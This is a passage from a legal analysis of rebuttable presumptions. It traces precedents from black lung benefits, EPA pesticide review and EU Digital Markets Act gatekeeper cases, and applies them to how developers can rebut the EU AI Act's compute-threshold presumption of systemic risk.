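Coal miners who breathe dust for years can develop pneumoconiosis, or black lung. Federal law provides benefits to miners totally disabled by the disease, but a doctor often cannot tell whether coal dust or something else, such as smoking, damaged a miner's lungs. Congress therefore created a presumption that black lung caused the disability if a miner has worked at least 15 years underground, or in similar conditions, and has a totally disabling lung impairment. Under *30 USC 921*, the only ways to rebut this presumption are to establish that the miner does not have the disease or that the impairment did not arise from work in a coal mine.

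The black lung statute imposes a burden of persuasion and permits only a few defences. It names only the Secretary of Labor, but rules that the Labor Department issued in 2013 hold mine operators to similar limits. An operator that admits the miner has black lung must show that the disease caused no part of the disability.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, thought the early black lung programme was much too generous. *Legislation Authorized Benefits Without Adequate Evidence of Black Lung or Disability* found that the medical evidence in most approved claims did not establish disability or death from the disease. The approvals were still lawful because the statute allowed officials to rely on presumptions, affidavits and inconclusive medical evidence. GAO (1982) also recommended that the Labor Department give more guidance on the evidence needed to rebut some presumptions.

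Congress abolished the 15-year presumption for new claims in 1981 and restored it in 2010. According to the Department of Labor, the 1981 law also let the department seek second opinions on miners' X-rays, so even a sharp fall in approvals afterward could not be attributed to the loss of the presumption alone. The 2010 change offers a cleaner comparison. The table uses the department's annual figures. The department calculates its approval rate only from claims it decided on their merits. The last column also includes claims that ended for other reasons, such as those the miner withdrew or abandoned.

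| Fiscal year | Approvals | Denials on the merits | Approval rate on the merits | Approval rate with other denials included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 492 | 2,086 | 19.1% | 13.7% |
| 2014 | 610 | 2,664 | 18.6% | 11.7% |
| 2018 | 1,398 | 2,761 | 33.6% | 20.9% |
| 2022 | 885 | 1,877 | 32.0% | 15.8% |
| 2025 | 768 | 2,005 | 27.7% | 13.8% |

On the department's measure, miners' chances rose from about one in five to about one in three before slipping back. The rise is consistent with a presumption with a burden of persuasion making a difference. But the rate was no higher in 2014, four years after the presumption returned, than in 2009. Mine operators, judges and miners' lawyers may have needed time to adjust, and the department's detailed rules did not come until 2013.

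Miners also became sicker. In 2018, researchers reported 416 cases of the most severe form of black lung at three Virginia clinics over about four years. A miner with that form qualifies under a separate conclusive presumption, so some of the increase in approvals may be unrelated to the 15-year rule.

The mix of claims also changed. The department made 3,709 decisions in 2010 and 6,181 in 2011, probably because the new law encouraged people to apply. By 2025, more than half of denials were for reasons other than the merits, compared with about a third in 2009. If more miners with weak claims gave up before a decision on the merits, the approval rate among the remaining claims would rise even if officials judged claims as before. When claims denied for other reasons are included, the 2025 approval rate was almost the same as in 2009.

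Even in the best year, miners lost two-thirds of the decisions on the merits. The presumption does not help a miner who cannot prove the basic facts, and one of those facts, total disability, is hard to prove. Training compute is much easier to prove, so a dispute over an AI presumption would be almost entirely about rebuttal.

### *Greenwich Collieries* and ties before an agency

The Labor Department also had a "true doubt" rule for claims that no presumption settled, under which the miner won if the evidence was evenly balanced. Coal operators said this rule violated the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs formal hearings at federal agencies. Under that act, whoever proposes an order has the "burden of proof" unless another statute provides otherwise.

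In *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the parties disputed whether "burden of proof" in the Administrative Procedure Act meant the burden of production or the burden of persuasion. If it meant only the burden of production, a miner could meet it with some evidence and still win when the evidence was evenly balanced, as the true doubt rule allowed. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that it meant the burden of persuasion, as lawyers had ordinarily understood the phrase by 1946, when the Act was passed. The true doubt rule was therefore unlawful, and miners who left the judge undecided would lose. The dissenters thought Congress had meant the burden of production.

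An American agency that held formal hearings on AI models would face the same restriction. If it proposed an order classifying a model as dangerous, it could not adopt its own rule that the developer loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. Congress could create such a rule by statute, as it did with the 15-year presumption. Congress could also apply the duties automatically and make the developer ask for an order releasing it from them, and the developer would then bear the burden.

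The case also casts some doubt on the later claim in *Goldman* that evenly balanced evidence is rare. Administrative judges had found the evidence balanced often enough that the department had a named rule for such cases, and the coal industry considered the rule important enough to challenge in the Supreme Court. Black lung hearings often depend on doctors who read the same X-rays differently, and a judge with no medical training may have no good reason to prefer either side. AI officials could be in a similar position when two laboratories disagree about what a model can do.

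### The presumption against pesticides

The closest American precedent for a compute threshold comes from pesticide regulation. A company must register a pesticide with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling it. By the 1970s, thousands of older products were on the market with little modern safety testing. In 1975, the agency adopted the Rebuttable Presumption Against Registration (RPAR). If a pesticide met any listed risk criterion, the EPA presumed that it should not be registered.

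Several of the criteria were numerical. A product met one if a skin dose of 40 milligrams or less per kilogram of body weight killed half of the test animals. A pesticide met another if spraying it directly onto water six inches deep would produce more than half the concentration that killed 50% of exposed aquatic organisms. The cancer criterion had no minimum dose, so a pesticide that caused tumours in laboratory mammals met it however little of the pesticide people were likely to encounter.

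These triggers measured hazard, meaning the harm a substance can do, but risk also depends on exposure. The manufacturer could rebut the presumption by proving that people and wildlife would not encounter enough of the pesticide to suffer significant harm, or that the EPA had wrongly found that the pesticide met the criteria. The manufacturer had 45 days to respond, and the EPA could allow 60 more. An AI rule could similarly use compute as the trigger and evidence about the model's abilities, safeguards and users as the rebuttal.

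The EPA both issued the presumption and judged the rebuttal. It published its case in a first position document, took comments from manufacturers and others, and then either ended the review or proposed restrictions. A manufacturer whose registration faced cancellation could ask for a formal hearing. A failed rebuttal did not necessarily lead to a ban, because the statute required the agency to weigh a pesticide's risks against its benefits.

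Manufacturers had short deadlines, but the EPA's reviews took years. The agency issued a presumption against chlorobenzilate, an insecticide used mainly on citrus fruit, in May 1976 and made its final decision in February 1979. It cancelled most uses but let some citrus growers continue under restrictions. It issued a presumption against ethylene dibromide, a fumigant that caused cancer in animals, in December 1977, but did not stop its main use, in soil, until September 1983, after the fumigant had turned up in groundwater.

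Delay was a problem throughout the EPA's pesticide work. GAO's *Delays and Unresolved Issues Plague New Pesticide Protection Programs* (1980) examined RPAR alongside a wider effort to reassess 35,000 registered products, which the auditors thought could take 15 years. In a later report, GAO expected reassessment to run into the 21st century at the EPA's then-current pace.

It is hard to say how many manufacturers rebutted the presumption. According to EPA's *Special Review Process*, the agency has reviewed more than 100 pesticides since the 1970s under RPAR and the procedure that replaced it. But a review could end because the evidence showed a lower risk than the agency had thought, which is a rebuttal in the ordinary sense, or because the manufacturer reduced the risk by changing how people used the product or voluntarily withdrew it. EPA's *Key Steps in the Special Review Process* treats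 new data and risk reduction by manufacturers as alternative grounds for ending a review. Neither the rate of formal rebuttal nor the rate of terminated reviews would therefore prove whether the presumption was unfair or easy to escape.

The EPA had so many products and so few staff that officials concentrated on chemicals that already worried them. That selection further limits the record, which cannot show what would have happened if the agency had applied the presumption to every pesticide that met the criteria.

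Several complaints led to RPAR's replacement. Manufacturers said the name alone damaged a product, because customers took a "presumption against registration" to mean that the EPA had already condemned it. The triggers could also set off a long review of a toxic product that hardly anyone was exposed to. In 1978, Congress required the agency to have a validated test or other significant evidence of risk before opening a public review. Environmental and labour groups complained that officials were settling cases in private meetings with manufacturers, and they sued.

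In 1985, the EPA replaced RPAR with Special Review. Under the new rules, in EPA's *Subpart A General Provisions*, the agency "may" open a review if a pesticide may pose, for example, a risk of serious acute injury to people. This gave officials discretion over whether to begin a review and replaced the fixed skin-dose figure with a general judgement about risk. The rules still "always" place the burden of persuasion on whoever wants the pesticide registered.

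The EPA could therefore give up the presumption without lightening manufacturers' formal burden, but it lost a trigger that outsiders could check. Anyone could compare a toxicity result with the old threshold and ask why the agency had not acted. Showing that officials should have used their discretion is much harder.

Neither version put much immediate pressure on manufacturers, because a pesticide normally stayed on sale during the review. A company that expected to lose could still profit from prolonging the argument, even if it bore the burden of persuasion. *Procedures for Regulation of Pesticides* (1993), a report for ACUS, the federal body that studies agency procedure, concluded that the pesticide statute's commands were only as effective as the procedures for carrying them out. An AI presumption would give the developer a reason to avoid delay if it had to follow the safety duties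 until it won its rebuttal.

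## Rebutting the gatekeeper presumption in the EU Digital Markets Act

The EU's 2022 Digital Markets Act (DMA) gives companies much less to gain from delay than American pesticide law did, which let a manufacturer keep selling its product while it argued with the regulator. The DMA imposes extra duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms other businesses depend on to reach customers online, and presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets numerical thresholds. The clause on rebutting this presumption closely resembles the one in the EU AI Act, and both use the phrase "sufficiently substantiated". EU officials and judges have already decided what that phrase requires from the owners of TikTok, Messenger and the Edge browser, so their decisions are probably the best guide to how they would read it for an AI model.

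A gatekeeper must have a significant impact on the EU market, run a service that is an "important gateway" between businesses and customers, and hold an entrenched position or be about to gain one. These requirements are qualitative, so the law presumes each is met when a company reaches certain numerical thresholds. It presumes a significant impact if the company offers the service in at least three member states and had either EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last year. It presumes that a service is an important gateway if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. It presumes an entrenched position if the service met those user thresholds in each of the last three years.

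### How a rebuttal works under Article 3(5)

A company counts its own users and must notify the European Commission within two months of crossing the thresholds. If it wants to argue that it is not a gatekeeper despite crossing them, it files its arguments with the notification and explains which of the three requirements each argument concerns. Under Article 3(5), it has to demonstrate that, "exceptionally" and because of the circumstances in which the service operates, it does not meet the requirements.

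The Commission may reject arguments that do not "manifestly" call the presumptions into question, and it then designates the company as a gatekeeper without further inquiry. If the arguments do, it may open a market investigation, which it tries to finish within five months. The Commission has also excluded services from designation without an investigation, though Article 3(5) does not mention this option. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, told the General Court (2024) that the Commission does this only when arguments "clearly and comprehensively" show that a service does not meet the requirements.

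The first companies filed notifications in July 2023, and the Commission responded on 5 September. Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small* reports the outcomes for six of the services whose owners tried to rebut the presumption. Four more appear in Meta's lawsuit over Messenger and Marketplace. In that case, Meta told the General Court (2026) that the Commission had accepted rebuttals for the other two, Gmail and Outlook.

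| Service | Commission's response in 2023 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung's browser | Accepted the rebuttal outright | Released |
| Gmail (Alphabet) and Outlook (Microsoft) | Accepted the rebuttals | Released |
| iMessage (Apple) | Opened an investigation | Released in February 2024 |
| Bing, Edge and Microsoft's advertising service | Opened an investigation | Released in February 2024; a rival challenged the decision on Edge and lost in September 2026 |
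| TikTok (ByteDance) | Rejected the rebuttal | General Court upheld the designation in July 2024; ByteDance appealed |
| Messenger (Meta) | Rejected the rebuttal | General Court upheld the designation in June 2026 |
| Marketplace (Meta) | Rejected the rebuttal | Commission lifted the designation in April 2025; General Court annulled it in June 2026 |

Seven of these ten services avoided designation at the first attempt. That success rate makes the presumption look easier to rebut than it would if every service that crossed the thresholds were included, because companies choose which services to contest. According to PPC Land's *Opera loses Edge gatekeeper case* (2026), Microsoft filed rebuttals for Bing, Edge and its advertising service when it notified the Commission, but not for Windows, which had also crossed the thresholds.

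The Commission designated none of the four services it investigated. The hard part for the companies was getting it to open an investigation, and ByteDance went to court over that step.

### TikTok and the "high degree of plausibility"

TikTok had 125 million EU users in 2022, nearly three times the threshold. ByteDance argued that it was still a challenger to Meta and Google, that most of its users also used rival platforms, and that its market value came mainly from Asia. It thought the Commission should have to investigate if a company raised doubts or brought prima facie evidence, meaning evidence that would support the company's case if unanswered.

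In July 2024 the General Court rejected that standard. It inferred from the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" that the standard of proof is high. The company bears the burden of proof and must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumptions are in question.

The judges also said that the law does not require a company to rebut the presumption once and for all. The Commission had written at one point that ByteDance needed "convincing" evidence, which would have been too strict if it meant that. The judges treated it as an isolated phrase in a decision that otherwise applied the right test.

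The court was fairly generous about what kinds of evidence count. One of the DMA's recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law, lists relevant facts, such as how far a service exceeds the user thresholds. For entrenchment, it lists only the number of years the service has exceeded them, which is almost the basic fact itself. The court pointed out that if nothing else counted, nobody could ever rebut the entrenchment presumption. That would have made it conclusive in practice, although Article 3(5) allows companies to rebut it.

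Companies may therefore submit quantitative or qualitative evidence if it relates directly to the presumptions. The recital excludes only economic arguments about how to define the market or the efficiencies that a company's conduct brings.

The court did find a legal error in the Commission's treatment of turnover. ByteDance's market value was above €75 billion, but its EU turnover had stayed below €7.5 billion in all three years. The Commission had dismissed the low turnover as irrelevant because either figure is enough to trigger the presumption. The court agreed that low turnover could not rebut the presumption by itself, since the presumption would then in effect require companies to cross both thresholds. But ByteDance could still use it, together with other evidence of a limited presence in the EU, to help rebut the presumption.

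The error did not change the result, because ByteDance's other arguments on this point had failed. For example, it had argued that its value came mainly from China, and the court replied that the company could use that value to strengthen its position in Europe. ByteDance would have had to prove that cultural or regulatory barriers prevented this, and TikTok's rapid growth in the EU suggested that they did not. A court can therefore uphold a decision even when officials wrongly ignored a piece of evidence, if the rest of the rebuttal is weak.

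Verfassungsblog's *ByteDance v. Commission* (2024) called the gatekeeper presumption a reversed burden of proof and defended it on three grounds: designation is not a punishment, the DMA was meant to avoid the slow work of proving a case under competition law, and the companies can afford to collect the evidence. The last reason is persuasive because the thresholds select very large companies.

### The appeal

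ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, which heard the case on 12 May 2026. ByteDance argued that Article 3(5) contains two tests. On its reading, a company that wants to escape designation must show that its case is exceptional, but one that only wants an investigation needs relevant arguments supported by evidence. It said the General Court had merged the two tests and made rebuttal excessively difficult.

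The Commission answered that there is one standard and that the company bears the burden throughout, including during an investigation. It also claimed some discretion over whether to open one. The judges asked whether ByteDance's two tests would produce different results. A Wolters Kluwer article describes it as reasonable for a company to rebut the presumption first and then use the investigation to contest designation itself, because the company cannot predict in a single filing how much evidence it will need. But the article says ByteDance's reading probably would not make the presumption much easier to rebut, since "manifestly" is demanding even without "exceptionally".

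Companies talk to the Commission before they file, which weakens the complaint about a single filing. ByteDance had four meetings with officials before it notified. Meta had at least six, and the Commission sent it at least seven requests for information. These exchanges should have given both companies some idea of what officials would want.

ByteDance had a stronger argument about the Commission's procedure. The Commission sent its preliminary views on 26 July 2023, and ByteDance replied a week later. ByteDance says the final decision relied on five new facts from online articles and blogs. The General Court accepted that the Commission had not told ByteDance it considered the company to have an ecosystem of connected services, but held that the Commission's other reasons were enough to reject ByteDance's argument. In the Meta case, the General Court confirmed that companies have a right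 to comment on the facts and law behind a designation. That right protects companies less if a court upholds the decision on other grounds despite a breach.

The main argument for a strict rebuttal standard is speed. Courthouse News' *TikTok tells Europe's top court it isn't Big Tech royalty* reports that ordinary competition cases took years while Google, Meta and Apple kept growing. The Commission's lawyers told the judges that the DMA exists to catch fast-growing platforms before they become entrenched. ByteDance replied that the Commission was applying the presumptions so aggressively that they caught challengers too.

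TikTok's history supports the Commission here. It launched in the EU in its current form in August 2018 and soon reached half the size of Facebook and Instagram there. The need for speed is a good reason to set early deadlines and reject weak arguments quickly, but a weaker reason to refuse an investigation when the arguments are respectable, since the investigations that began in September 2023 took only a little over five months.

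### The Advocate General's opinion

On 15 October 2026, Advocate General Andrea Biondi proposed in a non-binding opinion that the Court of Justice dismiss the appeal. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, reports that Biondi kept the "high degree of plausibility" standard and restated it as a requirement that a company's arguments be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". Biondi called the General Court's use of the word "exceptionally" "unfortunate".

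Biondi also read Article 3(5) as requiring the Commission to investigate if a company's arguments are good enough, writing that it "cannot reject those arguments without opening a market investigation". The article provides that the Commission "may" open an investigation in that case, and in June 2026 the General Court had held in the Meta case that this word gives the Commission discretion. If the Court of Justice agrees with Biondi, a company with a strong rebuttal will have a right to an investigation. It will still have to submit all its evidence with the notification, because Biondi would not let companies add any later.

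Schrepel objects that this reverses how the EU proves abuse of a dominant position under Article 102 of its founding treaty. In those cases, the authority has the burden of proof, the ordinary standard of proof applies, and a company can bring new evidence in court. The authority must also analyse evidence that the company's conduct could not shut out rivals. Schrepel accepts that the difference comes from the DMA's design, not from a mistake by Biondi.

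The contrast with Article 102 is not decisive by itself, because legislators wrote the DMA partly to escape those rules. Schrepel's more worrying finding is that, in a collection of 1,061 judgments, the phrase "high degree of plausibility" appeared only in the ByteDance judgment under appeal. Officials who must apply this standard therefore have very little case law to guide them.

The Court of Justice had apparently not ruled by early December 2026. It had asked Biondi for an opinion on only part of the appeal, so its judgment may also settle points he did not discuss.

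### Why Edge escaped and Messenger did not

Microsoft and Meta each argued that its service was small compared with its rivals, but only Microsoft succeeded. These different outcomes clarify the standard more than its wording does.

Opera Norway, which makes a competing browser, challenged the decision not to designate Edge before the General Court. Designation would have forced Microsoft to offer Edge users a choice of browsers, probably including Opera. The court dismissed the case, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release of 2 September, *Digital Markets Act* (2026). Edge had met the thresholds, but Microsoft had shown with sufficiently substantiated arguments that the browser was not an important gateway.

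PPC Land reports that Edge accounted for 5.8% of web page views in Europe in December 2022, compared with 59% for Chrome and 22% for Safari. It also reports that Edge had a larger share on Windows computers, with 20% to 30% of the time people spent in browsers, compared with 50% to 60% for Chrome. Microsoft preinstalls Edge on Windows and promotes it in other ways, but the court held that these advantages had not made Edge important enough. Edge also depends on Blink, a browser engine that Microsoft does not control.

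Opera objected that comparing Edge's usage with that of other browsers was in effect an analysis of market shares, which the recital forbids. The court disagreed because the Commission had not defined any market, and because a comparison with rivals is directly relevant to how important a gateway is. The basic fact, that Edge had a great many users, was true but misleading about its importance, because its main rival had ten times as many page views. The AI Act's term "high-impact capabilities" also involves a comparison with the leading models, so an AI developer could try a similar argument.

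Meta told the Commission that Messenger carried at most 5% of communications between businesses and consumers in the European Economic Area, and that far more such conversations took place by email. The General Court upheld the Commission's view that this was not enough to rebut the presumption. Meta had calculated its share by a method from competition law without explaining why that method was relevant. People can email each other across different providers, whereas Messenger users cannot freely write to people on other services. Messenger also had more than a million business users, against a threshold of 10,000.

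Meta added that 73% of people who used online messaging used more than one service. But the figure covered only Germany in 2021, and Meta had not shown how much time people spent on each service. Its evidence that users must agree before a business can message them failed because Meta had submitted it for the first time in court.

Most of these are defects in Meta's evidence and do not prove that Meta was wrong about Messenger. With EU-wide data, a better explanation and an earlier filing, Meta might at least have obtained an investigation, although the number of business users would still have weakened its case.

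An investigation can also strengthen a company's case. When the Commission investigated Edge, it questioned rival browser makers, website owners and developers, and fewer than a third of business users and other participants thought Edge important or crucial. In Opera's case, the court held that the Commission must investigate diligently and impartially, using its own powers to gather facts. Microsoft's first filing, unlike Meta's, was strong enough to trigger this duty.

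### Changing the service and going to court

Meta did better with Marketplace, its service for buying and selling goods. On 31 July 2023, four weeks after notifying the Commission, it limited how many listings each user could post. The Commission relied on data from the previous three years and designated Marketplace anyway. The General Court annulled that part of the decision in June 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Markets Act* (2026), which has the same title as the one on Edge, the General Court found that the Commission should have considered the change and had not properly explained why Marketplace still counted as a service through which businesses sell to consumers.

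That dispute was about whether Marketplace belonged to a category of service that the DMA covers. Meta did not win by rebutting the presumption, so the ruling does not lower the standard for a rebuttal. By the time of the ruling, the Commission had already lifted the designation, in April 2025, because Marketplace no longer had 10,000 business users after Meta made further changes in the winter of 2023–24. A developer that has trained its model has no such option, because it cannot reduce the compute it has already used.

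Apple's case adds little about rebuttal. Apple had avoided designation for iMessage but still challenged the Commission's classification of it as a service the DMA could cover. *Digital services* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) reports that the General Court ruled this challenge inadmissible in July 2026 because the classification alone imposed no duties on Apple. A company that wins its rebuttal has little reason to sue, and usually nobody else will ask a court whether the Commission was too lenient. Opera could sue because it was a direct competitor that stood to gain from a choice screen. If a regulator wrongly released an AI model, there might be nobody in a similar position to challenge the decision on the public's behalf.

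The timetable strengthens the presumption, because a company that fails to rebut it before the Commission must comply within six months of designation, even if it is challenging the decision in court. ByteDance asked the General Court for interim measures while its case was pending, but the court refused in February 2024. Meta had to apply the DMA's rules to Marketplace from March 2024 and did not get its annulment until more than two years later.

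### Between Thayer and Morgan

Thayer's rule would have helped ByteDance considerably. ByteDance had presented some real evidence, such as its low EU turnover and its users' activity on other platforms, which could have been enough to make the Commission prove that ByteDance was a gatekeeper. The Commission might have succeeded, since 125 million users would still have been strong evidence. But ByteDance would not have lost just because its arguments fell short of a "high degree of plausibility".

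Under Morgan's rule, ByteDance would have had to show that it was probably not a gatekeeper. At the first stage of the DMA's procedure, a company only has to put the presumption in serious doubt, but it must do so clearly and with good evidence.

Suppose the evidence leaves an official thinking a service is as likely as not to be an important gateway. The company wins under Thayer's rule and loses under Morgan's. Under the DMA, the official could reasonably open an investigation if that estimate rested on thorough EU-wide data, and refuse if it rested on a single survey from one country. The standard therefore lies between the two theories. It depends on the quality of the evidence as well as on which side the evidence favours, and works much like a demanding burden of production.

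An investigation brings the procedure closer to Morgan's rule. The presumption remains, and on the Commission's account the company still has the burden of proof, so evenly balanced evidence would lead to designation. The main difference from Morgan's rule is that the Commission has to look for evidence on both sides. It is unclear how much the burden matters at that stage, because the Commission designated none of the four services it investigated in the first round.

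## The EU AI Act's presumption for models above the compute threshold

The EU AI Act copies much of the rebuttal clause in the Digital Markets Act (DMA). Under the DMA, a company must "manifestly" call the presumptions into question, and if it does, the Commission can open a market investigation. Article 52 of the AI Act omits both the word "manifestly" and the investigation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) restore the word but not the investigation. A developer that meets the test therefore rebuts the presumption, whereas a company that meets the DMA's test might only get a market investigation.

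### What a developer can deny

Under Article 51(1), a general-purpose model belongs to the Act's strictest class, models "with systemic risk", if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer of a model in this class (the Act's "provider") must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

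The rebuttal clause does not quite fit this scheme. Under Article 52, a developer may argue that its model, "although it meets that requirement" (having high-impact capabilities), exceptionally presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Read literally, this covers a model that is as capable as the leading models but harmless, and not one that used a lot of compute and turned out mediocre. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the developer of a mediocre model can still show that it lacks systemic risks by showing that it lacks high-impact capabilities, because the Act defines those risks as specific to those capabilities.

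Most developers will probably deny that their models have the capabilities, because denying the risk is much harder. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole", if it can spread widely. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) argues that this category is so open-ended that it mostly reflects uncertainty about what these models will do. He cites a taxonomy with thirteen types of systemic risk and fifty contributing factors. A developer that admitted its model was at the frontier would have to rule out all of them, whereas one that denies the capabilities only has to compare its model with the leading ones.

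The presumption applies only to general-purpose models, so it does not cover a model that can perform only a narrow set of tasks, such as forecasting the weather or playing chess, however much compute was used to train it. The Commission decides whether a developer has rebutted the presumption, whereas Article 6(3) lets companies decide for themselves that certain AI systems are not high-risk.

### Production, persuasion or something in between

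Under Article 52(3), the Commission must reject a developer's arguments if they are "not sufficiently substantiated" and the developer "was not able to demonstrate" the absence of systemic risk. Suppose a developer files a well-documented comparison that leaves officials evenly divided about its model. Its arguments are well substantiated, but it has not demonstrated the absence of systemic risk, so only one of the two conditions for rejection is met. Because the text joins those conditions with "and", the developer could argue that the Commission has no duty to reject its arguments, and that good evidence is enough to win.

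That would be a burden of production, and other parts of the Commission's text support this reading. In paragraph 34 of the guidelines, the Commission writes that the developer bears "the burden of adducing evidence" against the presumption, which is how an English lawyer might describe Thayer's rule. The Act also provides a next step once the presumption disappears under that rule. The Commission can designate a model under Article 52(4), using criteria such as its size, training data and compute. It would then have to make its own case, with compute as one piece of evidence among several.

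However, there are good reasons to doubt this reading. The sentence about adducing evidence closely follows a recital of the DMA, and the General Court still required ByteDance to show a "high degree of plausibility" under the DMA. Article 52(3) specifies only when the Commission must reject arguments, not when it must accept them, and a model keeps its classification until the Commission accepts them. The two conditions joined by "and" may also describe the same failure, since arguments that demonstrate nothing are in one sense not sufficiently substantiated.

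The word "demonstrate", which appears in both paragraphs of Article 52 that deal with rebuttal and again in Recital 112, suggests a full burden of persuasion. On this reading, a developer loses if officials find the arguments evenly balanced. But the Act does not specify how convinced officials must be. In paragraph 37 of its guidelines, the Commission undertakes to check whether a developer has presented "sufficiently substantiated arguments manifestly calling into question this presumption", which a developer can do without proving the presumption false.

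Law firms' summaries leave unclear whether the developer bears a burden of production or of persuasion. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that the burden lies with the developer "to rebut the presumption", which fits either.

Officials will probably apply the intermediate standard in paragraph 37, because the Commission has announced it will base enforcement on its guidelines. EU courts also expect the Commission to follow its own published guidelines unless it has good reasons not to. If officials do apply that standard, *ByteDance* would be the obvious precedent for what "manifestly" requires.

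A developer could object that "manifestly" is not in the AI Act and that guidelines cannot make a statute stricter. The Commission accepts that its guidelines do not bind developers and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The General Court inferred the DMA's high standard from "exceptionally" and "manifestly" together. The AI Act contains only "exceptionally", and Advocate General Biondi has criticised the General Court's use of that word. Still, winning this argument might not help the developer, because without paragraph 37 the court would have to rely on the word "demonstrate", which could well require full persuasion.

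Paragraph 37 applies only to developers that deny their models have high-impact capabilities. The guidelines contain no lighter test for a developer that admits the capabilities but denies the risk, so that developer will probably have to prove that its model does not pose the risk.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) introduced the first scholarly commentary devoted to the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The commentary's general editor, Christoph Winter, said that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation".

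### Arguing about a model that does not exist yet

The timetable makes any rebuttal harder. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold, and it may present its rebuttal "with its notification". The Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before the main training run begins. A developer that plans a large run will therefore often have to file its rebuttal before it has a model to test.

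The guidelines allow for this by letting a developer submit expected benchmark results, for example by extrapolating from smaller models it has already trained. The Commission strongly advises adding anything else that bears on the model's capabilities, including its architecture, the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), how the developer selected the data, and which tools the model will use.

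This is a practical argument against the persuasion reading. Proving that a model lacks a capability is hard even after training, and a developer can hardly do it beforehand. If Parliament and the Council meant rebuttal to be possible at this stage, they must have meant "demonstrate" to allow for reasonable predictions. The Commission could answer that the legislators wrote "exceptionally" because they expected few developers to succeed.

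The timing of notification also affects the comparison with other models. Under the guidelines, the level of ability that counts as high-impact is expected to rise as the leading models improve, but officials ask whether a model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification". A developer that notifies in January and releases its model in September must compare its forecasts with January's leading models. By September its rivals may have released much better models, so the comparison may overstate how advanced the model is at release.

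If a model entered the class through the compute presumption, the Act gives its developer no set procedure for returning with better evidence. Article 52(5) lets a developer ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if the Commission designated its model under Article 52(4). A developer whose model was presumed to qualify could still ask the Commission to reconsider in light of important new facts, and EU administrative law sometimes requires an authority to do so.

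### Rules that add to the presumption's force

Compute triggers the presumption and also affects how hard it is to rebut. Under paragraph 39 of the guidelines, officials judging the rebuttal consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. As in *Baker Hughes*, a stronger initial case calls for a stronger rebuttal, so a developer whose model is just above 10²⁵ FLOP would need a much less persuasive rebuttal than one whose model is at 10²⁷.

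In paragraph 40 of the guidelines, the European Commission also refuses to release a model from the class because of existing or planned safety measures, which is probably the argument developers would most like to make. Even if a developer has trained its model to refuse dangerous requests and filters its output, the Commission considers that the model still poses systemic risks, which the developer must keep assessing and reducing.

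This rule makes sense because the classification obliges a developer to maintain its safeguards. If safeguards could defeat the classification, a developer could use them to win its rebuttal and then have no duty to keep them. However, the boundary between capabilities and safeguards is less clear than the rule suggests. The guidelines list data selection among the facts that bear on capabilities, so a developer that removed dangerous biology from its training data could present this as a fact about what the model can do, while one that blocked biology questions with a filter could not. Training a model to refuse falls between the two, since it changes the model itself. A developer might argue in court that this is one of the "specific characteristics" in Article 52(2).

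Even removing a model's knowledge of biology would do little to support a developer's claim that the model is not a frontier model, because it might still match the leading models at programming. The developer would have to argue instead that the model poses no systemic risk, which would mean ruling out many risks besides biological weapons.

Under paragraph 41, a developer's duties begin when its model meets the condition for classification and continue while the Commission considers the developer's arguments. Like an American pesticide maker, the developer may keep selling its product in the meantime, but it has to comply with the additional duties. One of those duties is to evaluate the model, so the developer may have to produce much of the evidence for or against its own rebuttal while it waits.

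Delay now favours the regulator, because Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision. A developer still waiting for one can formally call on the Commission to act and, if it does not respond within two months, sue it for failing to act. Meanwhile, the duties have practical consequences. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions.

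A successful rebuttal is also provisional. Paragraph 42 of the guidelines requires the developer to notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the information turns out to have been substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It treats all of a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a developer that rebuts the presumption with forecasts and then greatly improves the model through further training must notify the Commission again.

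The threat of reversal should discourage developers from filing only their best test results, but reversal depends on someone finding the results they left out. In November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

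### A decision without an investigation

Article 52 has no stage like the market investigation under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) that helped Microsoft's case over Edge. Officials read the developer's file and then accept or reject it. A developer with a respectable but incomplete case might obtain an investigation under the DMA, but under Article 52 it risks immediate rejection.

The developer has a right to be heard. In its guidelines, the European Commission promises that before rejecting the developer's arguments, it will send the developer a draft of the decision and give it access to the Commission's file, subject to other parties' confidentiality. The Commission must also give reasons. These promises restate rights in Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which would bind the Commission even without the guidelines.

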